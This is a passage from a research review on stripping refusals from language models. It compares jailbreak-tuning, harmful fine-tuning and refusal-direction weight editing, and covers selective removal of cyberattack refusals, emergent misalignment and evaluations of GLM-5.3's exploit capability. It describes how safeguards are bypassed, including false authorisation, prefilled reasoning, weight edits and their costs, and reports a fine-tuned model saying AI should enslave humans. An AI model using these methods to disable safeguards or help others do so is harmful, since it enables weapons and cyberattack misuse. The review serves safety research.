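Jailbreak-tuning, which FAR.AI had developed earlier, was the most damaging attack in TamperBench on 14 of the 21 models. Its harmful training examples include a jailbreak, so the model learns to comply whenever a prompt contains that jailbreak. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) applied the attack to a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. This version was a 70-billion-weight Llama model trained to imitate the full R1, which is more than nine times larger.

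They also attacked three closed models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The companies let customers fine-tune these models through a hosted service. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused nearly everything, and the highest StrongREJECT score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%.

Murphy and colleagues also looked for individual questions that the R1 version kept refusing. Across more than 30 variants of the attack, the question it refused most often still got an answer seven times, and the next most refused got an answer 15 times. The other models behaved similarly, so no type of request in the test was reliably refused.

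In July, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) extended the work to nine closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in *Jailbreak-Tuning*. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful examples alone produced a score of only about 0.35. An innocuous instruction about writing style has no effect as a jailbreak by itself, but adding one to the training examples raised the score to 0.7 or more. The researchers do not know why. Jailbreak-tuning preserved general knowledge in three of the four OpenAI models they checked but reduced it in GPT-4.1 mini.

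The results on closed models show that keeping the weights private does not protect refusals if customers can fine-tune the model, even when the company screens their training data. But a company that hosts a model can also filter its answers. According to *Illusory Safety*, a simple filter would have stopped the attacks used in that paper.

### Fine-tuning and weight editing compared

The Safety Gap study is the best direct comparison of weight editing and fine-tuning on harmful examples, because it used both methods on the same models. In all nine models where both methods worked, the edited version complied more often than the fine-tuned one in all three harm categories.

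Weight editing also did less damage to ordinary answers than harmful fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues asked each model 100 trivia questions and had another AI model grade the replies. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the grade by 5 to 23 percentage points, generally more in the smaller models. Weight editing lowered it by 2 points at most, except in one small Qwen model, where the drop was 5 points.

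The two methods also differ in reliability. Fine-tuning ran on every model, but compliance on biology ranged from 51% to 98%. Where editing worked, compliance ranged from 67% to 100%. Editing failed on the smallest Qwen model, in which the researchers found no direction that controlled refusal without also disturbing harmless answers. They also could not produce a good edit of the largest Llama model, which their hardware could not handle at full precision.

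The comparison somewhat favored the editing procedure, which tries many candidate directions and rejects those that change the model's response to harmless requests, so it is bound to preserve ordinary answers fairly well. The fine-tuning used one small dataset and had no comparable step to preserve those answers. Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned on a different dataset and brought refusals below 1%. The searches in TamperBench also produced very harmful models that kept at least 90% of their general score.

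Editing's advantage may not carry over to newer reasoning models, some of which spread refusal over many dimensions. Fine-tuning, unlike editing, does not depend on finding a refusal direction.

How much ability a model appears to lose in fine-tuning depends partly on how researchers test it. Dombrowski and colleagues found that most models' scores on multiple-choice biology questions barely changed, even where their trivia answers had become much worse. Picking the right option from four is easier than writing a good answer, and several of the reassuring results from 2023 come from multiple-choice tests. But Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the models' written replies to everyday requests, and saw no obvious difference after fine-tuning, so the damage, though common, is avoidable.

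### What refusal counts miss

The simplest way to count refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I cannot fulfil your request". Lermen and colleagues used only this search on one of their two benchmarks, and on the other they added a human reader to catch refusals it had missed. Phrase matching can miss replies that dodge the question without using a listed phrase, and it can count a reply as a refusal when the model uses one but then answers anyway. Yang and colleagues saw models call a request illegal and then give the user what they wanted, so they checked by hand the replies left over from their automatic filter.

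Some replies are neither refusals nor answers. Hossain and colleagues read small samples of output themselves and found that, before any tampering, the 1-billion-parameter Llama base model neither refused nor answered any of ten harmful requests. It continued the user's text in nine cases and produced nonsense in the tenth. The Mistral base model was incoherent in four of ten cases. Counting only refusals would rank both models among the most dangerous in the study.

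A model that complies with a request may also answer it poorly. When prompted for a newspaper article denying that smoking is harmful, the model fine-tuned by Lermen and colleagues produced one, but the article included more than one statement that smoking is dangerous.

StrongREJECT also rates how specific and convincing an answer is, so a low score can come from refusals or from weak answers. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its answers were vaguer and less persuasive, not because it was more resistant. The two refused at nearly the same rate (12% and 10%).

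The judge does not check whether an answer is correct, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, so fluent, detailed instructions can score close to 1 even if they are wrong. One of their earlier attacks on the R1 version looked like their best result, reaching 93% with refusals down to 1.7%. When they read the output, they found that the model had stopped reasoning altogether and its answers had become much worse, so they reported a lower-scoring attack whose answers they had inspected.

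Different measures of harmfulness also agree only moderately. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues compared changes in StrongREJECT scores with changes in three other safety tests and found correlations between 0.54 and 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two versions of the StrongREJECT judge gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model average scores of 0.85 and 0.76 after malicious attacks, so a gap of a few hundredths between two models or methods means little.

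The Safety Gap study calculates a model's usable capability by multiplying its compliance by its knowledge. This accounts for correctness only through separate multiple-choice questions, and it doesn't measure how well the modified model writes. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model has a usable capability of 0.53 in biology, but its trivia grade fell from 0.93 to 0.70. If its dangerous answers got worse in the same proportion, its usable capability would be closer to 0.40, but nobody has measured whether they did.

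Averaging is the largest problem in testing whether refusals in one category can survive. StrongREJECT has 60 questions in six categories. If the categories are equal in size, a model that answers five of them perfectly and refuses everything in the sixth still scores 0.83, which is higher than the worst result for some models in TamperBench. The categories also don't match the ones that matter most here, since StrongREJECT puts cybercrime under non-violent crime, with fraud and vandalism. The Safety Gap study scores biology, chemistry and cyberattacks separately, which gives much better evidence that an untargeted removal eliminates refusals in all three.

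## Experiments that remove one category of refusal

Editing a model can remove many of its refusals about cyberattacks while keeping most of its refusals about chemical and biological weapons. The clearest example is an edited version of Kimi K2, a roughly trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The same kind of edit separated the two categories much less well in most other models. Researchers have also separated categories by other methods, but usually only when they deliberately protected the refusals they were not targeting.

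### A cyberattack edit on 24 models

The Kimi K2 result comes from *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, which Vadym Hadetskyi and two colleagues published in July 2026. They work at Cracken AI, which builds AI agents for offensive security, meaning attacks on computer systems with the owner's permission. They wanted a model that would do this work without refusing, so they had a commercial interest in showing that selective removal is possible.

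The researchers estimated a direction that separates requests for help with an attack from harmless questions about the same technical subjects, and edited the weights of 24 open-weight models to suppress it. Their earlier attempts, based on more general requests, had removed refusals in every category.

The Cracken researchers tested the edited models on a set of prompts they wrote themselves and a set of 360 harmful requests they assembled from established benchmarks. Only the benchmark set has a category for chemical and biological weapons. The table shows Kimi K2's refusal rates before and after the edit.

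| Category | Researchers' own prompts | Established benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 100% → 7% | 88% → 51% |
| Chemical and biological | no such category | 100% → 88% |
| Misinformation | 100% → 88% | 98% → 74% |
| Violence | 100% → 75% | no such category |
| Illegal goods | 100% → 56% | no such category |
| Illegal activities | no such category | 91% → 85% |
| Privacy violation | 100% → 44% | no such category |
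| Explicit content | 100% → 100% | no such category |
| Harassment | no such category | 88% → 74% |
| Copyright | no such category | 50% → 40% |

The edited model refused almost none of the cyberattack requests in the researchers' own prompts, but it still refused about half of those in the benchmarks. Edited models complied less readily the less a request resembled those used to find the direction. The benchmark figure is therefore the better guide to how the model treats cyberattack requests in general.

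Refusals in other categories also fell on both sets. The model lost more than half of its privacy refusals and almost half of its refusals about illegal goods. Misinformation refusals fell by 12 percentage points on one set and 24 on the other, so categories with the same name can give different results.

### How precise the Kimi K2 figures are

The edited model refused 44 of the 50 chemical and biological requests, or 88%. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is wide, from roughly 76% to 94%. For cyberattacks, with 106 prompts, the interval is about 42% to 60%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the categories is unlikely to be due to chance.

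Six non-refusals in 50 replies could still be serious, because someone seeking help with a weapon can rephrase a request until the model answers. The category also combines chemical and biological requests, so the refusal rate for biological weapons alone may not be 88%.

The researchers' own prompts give even less precise results outside cybersecurity. They include at most 32 harmful requests about privacy, so a refusal rate of 44% has a confidence interval of about 28% to 61%. They include at most 16 about explicit content, so a model that refused all of them could still have a true refusal rate of around 80%.

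The researchers counted refusals by searching replies for 31 phrase patterns. The usual errors of phrase matching could exaggerate the effect on cyberattack requests and make refusals in other categories look more intact than they are. The count also doesn't show whether the answers to cyberattack requests were useful. The edit preserved general knowledge, with no model losing more than 2.8 percentage points on a standard test.

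All the prompts were in English, so the results don't show whether the edit is equally selective in other languages.

After the edit aimed at cyberattacks, Kimi K2's other refusals are intact only in the weaker sense that the model still refuses those requests. The researchers did not go on to attack these remaining refusals. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* reports that publicly available versions of Kimi K2, which other people modified to remove refusals more broadly, refuse only 0% to 20% of requests in any category.

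### Why Kimi K2 is an exception

Across all 24 models, the edit reduced refusals in the targeted category only slightly more than in the others. The next table gives the average fall in refusals on the benchmark prompts, in percentage points, with Kimi K2 for comparison.

| Category | Mean fall, 24 models | Median fall, 24 models | Fall in Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 22.3 | 17.0 | 24 |
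| Cyberattacks | 15.5 | 11.5 | 37 |
| Harassment | 14.0 | 10.0 | 14 |
| Chemical and biological | 13.3 | 8.0 | 12 |
| Illegal activities | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Copyright | 8.2 | 5.0 | 10 |

On average, cyberattack refusals fell only 2.2 percentage points further than chemical and biological ones, which is about one prompt in 50. Misinformation refusals fell the most, although the edit did not target them.

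Kimi K2's refusals about cyberattacks fell more than twice as far as the average, while its refusals about chemical and biological topics, misinformation, harassment and copyright fell about as much as the average. It was the only model in which the targeted category fell much more than every other, though the researchers also describe a 12-billion-weight Gemma model as fairly selective.

The researchers refined their method until it worked on Kimi K2, then applied a fixed version to the whole group. More tuning might have made the edit selective in other models too, or few models may separate the categories well enough for any tuning to help. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

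Results for the other models varied widely. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, lost no refusals, while Phi-4-mini and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model lost refusals in every category. Size did not predict the outcome, even within one family, since refusals fell by 38.9 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 1.4 points in the 14-billion-parameter one.

The researchers consider the type of safety training the best predictor of how many refusals a model loses. Models trained on pairs of better and worse answers tended to lose the most. The researchers report consistently small losses, of 5 to 8 points, for models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the better answers among several attempts. But the Qwen3 model that lost 38.9 points was also trained with GRPO. All the GRPO models in the study are from the Qwen3 family, so the study can't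 separate the effect of the training method from the effects of other traits those models share.

A model that resists this edit may still be easy to modify. The researchers acknowledge that other tools can remove refusals from models such as Mistral Large, although those tools remove them in every category. The resistance therefore does little to stop an attacker who doesn't mind removing them all.

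Misinformation refusals may have fallen so much because they were weaker to begin with. The Cracken researchers suggest that some categories take a smaller modification to remove. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which attacked a different group of models using prompts rather than changes to their weights, found that misinformation and cybercrime were on average the easiest categories to break. It used the categories of HarmBench, one of the benchmarks in the Cracken study. When it sorted the same requests under another scheme, biochemical misuse joined the weakest categories. This change shows that a ranking of categories depends heavily on how they are defined, although some groups in the second scheme contain only a handful of requests.

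### What the measured overlaps predict

The Cracken researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the refusal directions for different categories, averaged over five models. On their own prompts, the lowest similarities were between cyberattacks and each of the other categories, ranging from 0.56 to 0.70. The highest was 0.94, between illegal goods and violence.

The table below shows the losses these similarities imply if removing one direction leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of another. It also shows the stricter measure, 1 − c², and the refusal rates implied by the earlier invented example, in which a model initially refuses 98% of requests in the untargeted category.

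| Direction removed, and category affected | c | √(1 − c²) | Refusal rate | 1 − c² | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, least similar category | 0.56 | 0.83 | 92% | 0.69 | 74% |
| Cyberattacks, most similar category | 0.70 | 0.71 | 79% | 0.51 | 19% |
| Illegal goods, violence | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0% | 0.12 | 0% |

By this estimate, cyberattacks are among the better candidates for selective removal, while removing refusals about illegal goods would almost certainly remove those about violence too. The predicted spillover from cyberattacks ranges from slight to severe. Kimi K2's results fall within that range, with between 44% and 100% of refusals in the other categories surviving on the researchers' own prompts.

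This only weakly supports the geometry, because Kimi K2 was not one of the five models measured. The researchers classify two of those five as resistant to the edit and two more as only partly affected, so a fairly distinct cyberattack direction evidently isn't enough to make selective removal work.

The similarities may also be too high, because the researchers measured every category against the same harmless prompts. Suppose each direction consists of a common part of length s and a part of its own, of length u, at right angles to everything else. The similarity between any two directions is then

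c = s² ÷ (s² + u²).

When the common and separate parts are equally long, the similarity c is 0.5. When c is 0.6, the common part is only about 1.2 times as long as the separate one, and some of it may have nothing to do with refusal.

The choice of harmless prompts could also explain why cyberattacks look distinct. More than half of the researchers' own prompts concern cybersecurity. If most of the harmless ones do too, the direction for every other category would include a change of subject away from cybersecurity, making those directions resemble one another. But cyberattacks and copyright had the two most distinct directions on the benchmark prompts.

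*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) tested category-specific harm signals directly in three models of similar size. It took the direction for each harm category and subtracted its overlap with general harmfulness. The remainder could still make a model refuse, though how well this worked varied between models. It could also strengthen the general harm signal in later layers, even though the two were at right angles where the researchers intervened. Categories can therefore have their own signals that still affect a shared one, which would allow selective removal but make some spillover likely.

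### Removing refusals about weapons of mass destruction

Selective removal can also target the most dangerous categories. In *RepIt*, Siu, Henry and colleagues (2025) suppressed refusals about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, one category at a time, in five open-weight models with about 4 to 24 billion weights. They tried to preserve refusals in 21 other categories, including fraud, hate speech and physical harm.

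Suppressing the whole direction for the targeted category also made the models answer many other harmful requests. So the researchers subtracted some of what this direction shared with the other categories' directions and suppressed only the rest. The models then gave harmful answers to 40% to 70% of requests in the targeted category and to about 10% of the others. The researchers altered the models' activity while the models ran, but a permanent edit to the weights would have the same effect.

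The low spillover is partly a result of the design. Siu and colleagues subtracted only as much as was needed to keep harmful answers in the other categories below 10% on a separate sample of prompts. But refusals also held up well on four safety benchmarks that weren't used in the edit.

Making the attack more selective made it less effective. The part of the direction that the target category shared with other categories could suppress the target's refusals by itself, often better than the full direction could, so subtracting it removed some of what made the edit effective. An attacker who wants answers about weapons and doesn't need to preserve other refusals would do better to remove refusals broadly. Siu and colleagues worry more about someone who wants a model to pass standard safety tests while still answering questions about weapons.

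Before the correction, suppressing the target's direction affected other categories more in the models with 9 and 24 billion weights than in those with about 4 billion. If this trend continued, selective removal would be harder in larger models. Kimi K2 is far larger and is the most selective example in the Cracken study, but the two studies used different methods and prompts, so we can't tell from them whether size matters.

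When Siu and colleagues tried to remove refusals of cyberattack requests, they didn't try to preserve refusals about malware, because the two subjects are so close. The models kept refusing malware requests anyway. A person would probably put both under cybersecurity, but the models apparently handled them differently. Siu and colleagues also found that existing tests of requests about weapons of mass destruction underestimated how much their modified models would answer. Even if a model still refuses the test requests in a category called "chemical and biological", it may answer others that a person would place there.

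*RepIt* shows that refusals about biological weapons can be removed while most others remain. It doesn't show whether biological weapons refusals survive when someone removes the ones about cyberattacks, because none of the 21 protected categories was specifically about biological weapons. An AI model classified replies as harmful or safe, and it did not require answers to be correct. One tested model's answer counted as harmful even though it named the wrong virus.

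Harmful answers in different categories depend partly on the same weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified the weights that contribute most to harmful answers and set them to zero. Zeroing at most about 0.001% of a model's weights made it give far fewer harmful answers, even under attacks that suppress refusals. When the researchers chose the weights using only malware requests, harmful answers about physical harm and hate speech also fell substantially.

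Orgad and colleagues studied how a model writes a harmful answer, not how it decides whether to refuse. A model could have partly separate triggers for refusing different subjects and still use much the same weights to answer all of them. Their results are therefore compatible with removing one category of refusal and leaving the others intact, but they are evidence against the idea that each harm category is self-contained.

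### Training away one category

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained two models with about 7 billion weights each, one from Mistral and one from the Qwen family, to stop giving their usual refusals on one subject. In one experiment the subject was cybersecurity, and in another it was "safety", a group of dangerous requests from public test sets.

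They then measured refusals in seven categories. The table leaves out three where the original models refused fewer than half of the requests, so refusal rates there could not fall much.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 67% | 94% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Mistral, cybersecurity refusals removed | 6% | 64% | 94.5% | 99% |
| Mistral, safety refusals removed | 10% | 37% | 39.5% | 96.5% |
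| Qwen, original | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen, cybersecurity refusals removed | 10% | 91% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Qwen, safety refusals removed | 13% | 18% | 62% | 71% |

Removing cybersecurity refusals had little effect on the other categories in the Qwen model. In the Mistral model, it lowered the safety refusal rate by 30 percentage points but left bias and toxicity refusals almost unchanged. Removing safety refusals had a much larger effect and nearly eliminated cybersecurity refusals in both models. So spillover between two categories can be much stronger in one direction than the other.

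This may be partly because the "safety" category covers a wide range of dangerous requests, which probably involve more of whatever the categories have in common. Mushtaq and colleagues found that, in the Mistral model's internal activity, the cybersecurity direction mainly resembled safety requests, while the safety direction overlapped with every other category, which fits the spillover they observed. The comparison is not quite even for Qwen, because they retrained the whole model to remove its safety refusals but used a lighter form of training for cybersecurity. Neither experiment had a separate category for biological weapons.

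Adding examples of refusals in the other categories to the training data prevented much of the spillover. In one version of the safety experiment, fine-tuning the Mistral model to comply with dangerous requests lowered its refusal rate to 17% for cybersecurity and 45% for bias. With the added refusals, those rates were 99% and 96%, while the model still refused only 28% of safety requests. The Qwen model's rates recovered only to 75% for cybersecurity and 85% for bias. Its score on a general knowledge test also fell from 71.7% to 63%, although most of that loss occurred without the added refusals too.

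These results suggest that someone who tries to preserve the other refusals can often keep most of them, but that without such an effort, training on even a very narrow subject may weaken them too. Microsoft (2026) trained 15 open-weight models on a single request for misinformation, which mentioned neither violence nor illegal activity, and rewarded them for detailed, direct compliance. The training weakened the guardrails of all 15 models. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model became more vulnerable in every category of a broad safety benchmark.

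Microsoft's result agrees with the fine-tuning studies of 2023, in which models trained on a few kinds of harm also began to answer requests about others. It seems to conflict with the cybersecurity experiment by Mushtaq and colleagues, where most refusals on other subjects survived without any special protection. The training method may explain the difference. Microsoft rewarded a general habit of doing what the user asks, whereas Mushtaq and colleagues penalised a model's specific refusals of cybersecurity requests. But the studies also used different subjects, tests and amounts of training, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

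### Emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly in ways that have little to do with refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original model. The researchers call this emergent misalignment and also found it in an open-weight Qwen model.

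Emergent misalignment is poor evidence about whether refusals in one category survive the removal of another, although it might look like an extreme case of spillover from cybersecurity to everything else. The models trained on insecure code typically continued to refuse explicit harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests answered them but did not show the same broad misalignment.

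Betley and colleagues did not see similar misalignment when the user in the training examples openly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. A security team that trains a model on openly requested attack code may therefore avoid this side effect, though the training could still weaken the model's refusals.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the effects of narrow fine-tuning on several kinds of behaviour separately. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 narrow datasets, such as insecure code and incorrect financial advice, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training. One of the eight behaviours they tested was giving dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) matters. For each behaviour, they calculated

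shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

A model that gave harmful replies 10% of the time before training and 28% afterwards would have a shift of 0.2.

The CBRN shift was the smallest of the eight in six of the models. Averaged over the 13 datasets, it was 0.176 in the most affected model, Ministral 3 14B, and at most 0.08 in the others. The same average for other dangerous content, which includes malware, was 0.643 in Ministral and at most 0.275 in the others. Overall refusal rates changed little, ranging from a fall of 6.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.8 across the models.

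CBRN refusals may have persisted because their signals were further above the threshold for refusing, but Domingues and colleagues did not measure this. The training also wasn't designed to remove refusals. When Dombrowski and colleagues set out to remove refusals, those about biological and chemical weapons largely disappeared along with those about cyberattacks.

The two newest models barely changed on average, shifting by 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. The researchers suspect that their fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture, so the result may not mean that the model is more robust. They also ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

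How far misalignment spreads may depend partly on patterns in the model that exist before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning changed the activity for training prompts and unrelated test prompts in overlapping ways. Orgad and colleagues found a similar overlap in the weights. Disabling the weights linked to misalignment from training on one narrow subject usually also reduced misalignment caused by training on another.

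Superficial features of the training data can also change the result. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Two datasets on the same narrow subject could therefore have different side effects, so a developer who fine-tunes a model for security work would need to retest the other categories of refusal after each run.

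## Evaluations of released models by developers, governments and independent testers

Laboratory studies of refusal removal mostly count the refusals that remain. Developers and governments that evaluate a model around the time of its release also test what somebody could do with it. Some strip or train away the safeguards first, and others test the model as published. Most of their results concern cyberattacks, and only a few cover biology.

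### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could, a process that *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

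OpenAI had already accepted that attackers could train away the model's refusals, so it would not have learned much about the risk from the published version's refusal rate. Once the refusals are gone, an attacker can use whatever dangerous capability the model has. Malicious fine-tuning is also meant to raise that capability. Web access matters because OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data, and a model that can search might recover some of it.

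Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below "High" for both biological and cyber risk. High is the level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and concluded that it might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public but did not substantially advance the frontier. Both comparisons contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

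The comparison with other open models would make a poor general rule. If every developer may publish a model slightly more capable than the best one already available, many small increases can add up to a large one. The comparison with o3 is sounder because it refers to a fixed level of risk.

Neither comparison is much evidence about the open models of 2026, which are far more capable. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated it roughly level overall with GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model from December 2025. Two months later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which turned out to be much better at attacking software.

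### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights on 25 August (noze, *GLM-5.3*). A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic compared the model with their company's Claude Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it could independently build sophisticated exploits (working code that takes advantage of software flaws).

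*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises two tests of how well GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview exploit software flaws. The first used known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The second had 100 tasks based on flaws in open-source projects. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of them and Mythos Preview in 6%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

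GLM-5.2 had scored zero on the 100 tasks, and Anthropic considers the move from zero to 4% to be crossing a threshold. Four tasks are limited evidence for that, but other results support a real improvement. One Anthropic researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model.

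### What it took to remove GLM-5.3's refusals

GLM-5.3 refuses if a user asks it outright to attack a critical system. Anthropic tried three ways around this in a simulated environment, running each variant 50 times. Telling the model that the attack was an authorised exercise made it comply 64% of the time. Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it, as if it had already decided to go ahead, raised this to 92%. Qi and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that models already partway into a harmful answer often continued it. Editing the weights to suppress refusals brought compliance to 100%.

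Fasano and colleagues add that these attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But Vonk points out that only the false explanation could be tried on Claude, because Anthropic's customers can't write the model's reasoning or edit its weights. The contrast is therefore at least as much evidence of the effect of keeping weights private as of Claude's refusals being better.

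Anthropic also found that the edited model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse than before on science questions. Compliance with the harmful requests therefore rose from under 10% to at least 88%. If the model's other abilities held up equally well, the edit increased its usable capability on such requests at least about ninefold.

Removing guardrails from GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need closer to 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. Both figures work out to $2 per GPU-hour, which covers computing but not wages. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 doing the same to a 70-billion-parameter model. GLM-5.3 is much harder to handle because its weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware. Even so, a criminal group or a company could easily afford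 the cost, and only one person has to pay it if they share the modified model. Other people put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

Vonk gives no separate refusal rates for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the 2% to 12% range can't show directly whether one category survived better than the other. It does limit how much could have survived. If the model refused a fraction R of all the requests in a test, and a share s of them concerned biological weapons, then it refused at most

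R ÷ s

of the requests about biological weapons. With R at 12%, a category that made up half of the test could have a refusal rate of no more than 24%, and one that made up a fifth could have no more than 60%. A category that made up a tenth of the test or less could have kept all its refusals without raising the total above 12%. That would be surprising after an edit meant to suppress refusals in general, given that similar edits in the Safety Gap study removed refusals about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks together.

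### Interests and competing accounts

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it doesn't publish its own weights and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk notes that the analysis ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, which could reflect real concern and also suit the company. Wright (2026) argues in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* that fears about open-weight models have at least as much to do with winning the AI race as with safety.

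The most contestable claim in Anthropic's analysis is that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Z.ai briefly held back the weights to test and strengthen its protections. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that these included systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai said it had designed them to distinguish harmful activity from legitimate work such as fixing bugs or authorised security testing.

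Only one of these layers, the training, is part of the weights and so remains in a downloaded copy. It had an effect, since the unmodified model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. Anthropic's description is fair if it means that a determined user can get past the refusals, but it understates how often the model refuses when someone openly asks for help with something harmful.

Anthropic is not the only source for the capability findings. CAISI published its own assessment 12 days earlier and, as Vonk reports, called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". CAISI also found the model clearly weaker than the best US models, which readers might overlook when they see Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview.

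### Why scores on the same test differ

Anthropic and CAISI both tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a public test built around 41 flaws in V8, and their scores look irreconcilable. Anthropic reports 50 successes in 410 attempts (12%), while CAISI reports a score of 61.1%. The table also includes results for Kimi K3, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K2, from a joint assessment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI (2026).

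| Model | Tester | ExploitBench score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | 21.4% | Steps towards an exploit |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI / CAISI, July 2026 | 24% | Steps towards an exploit |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI, July 2026 | 32% | Steps towards an exploit |
| Mythos Preview | CAISI, July 2026 | 57.2% | Steps towards an exploit |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, September 2026, in Vonk | 61.1% | Steps towards an exploit, best of three attempts |
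| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, in Vonk | 12% | Complete exploits, every attempt |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, in Vonk | 14% | Complete exploits, every attempt |

ExploitBench divides building an exploit into 16 steps, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI gives credit for each step a model reaches, while Anthropic counts only complete exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32% with partial credit but did not reach the final and most serious step for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached that step for 20 of the flaws on average.

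CAISI also took the best of three attempts at each task. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is

1 − (1 − p)³.

If attempts were independent, taking the best of three would raise Anthropic's 12% to 32%. The true figure would be lower, because a model tends to succeed repeatedly on the easier flaws and fail repeatedly on the harder ones. Partial credit could account for most of the remaining gap to 61.1%.

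The rise from 21.4% for GLM-5.2 to 61.1% for GLM-5.3 probably overstates the improvement because of the best-of-three rule. CAISI's July report describes partial credit but doesn't mention taking the best of several attempts. The two July scores for GLM-5.2 also differ slightly, for no stated reason.

A similar problem affects ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best US model scored 44.4%. According to noze, Z.ai's version of the test based the time limit on how fast each model produces text instead of on clock time. Its results therefore aren't directly comparable with CAISI's.

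Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview is consistent with CAISI's claim that GLM-5.3 trails the best US models by about four months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August.

### How far open models trail on cyberattacks

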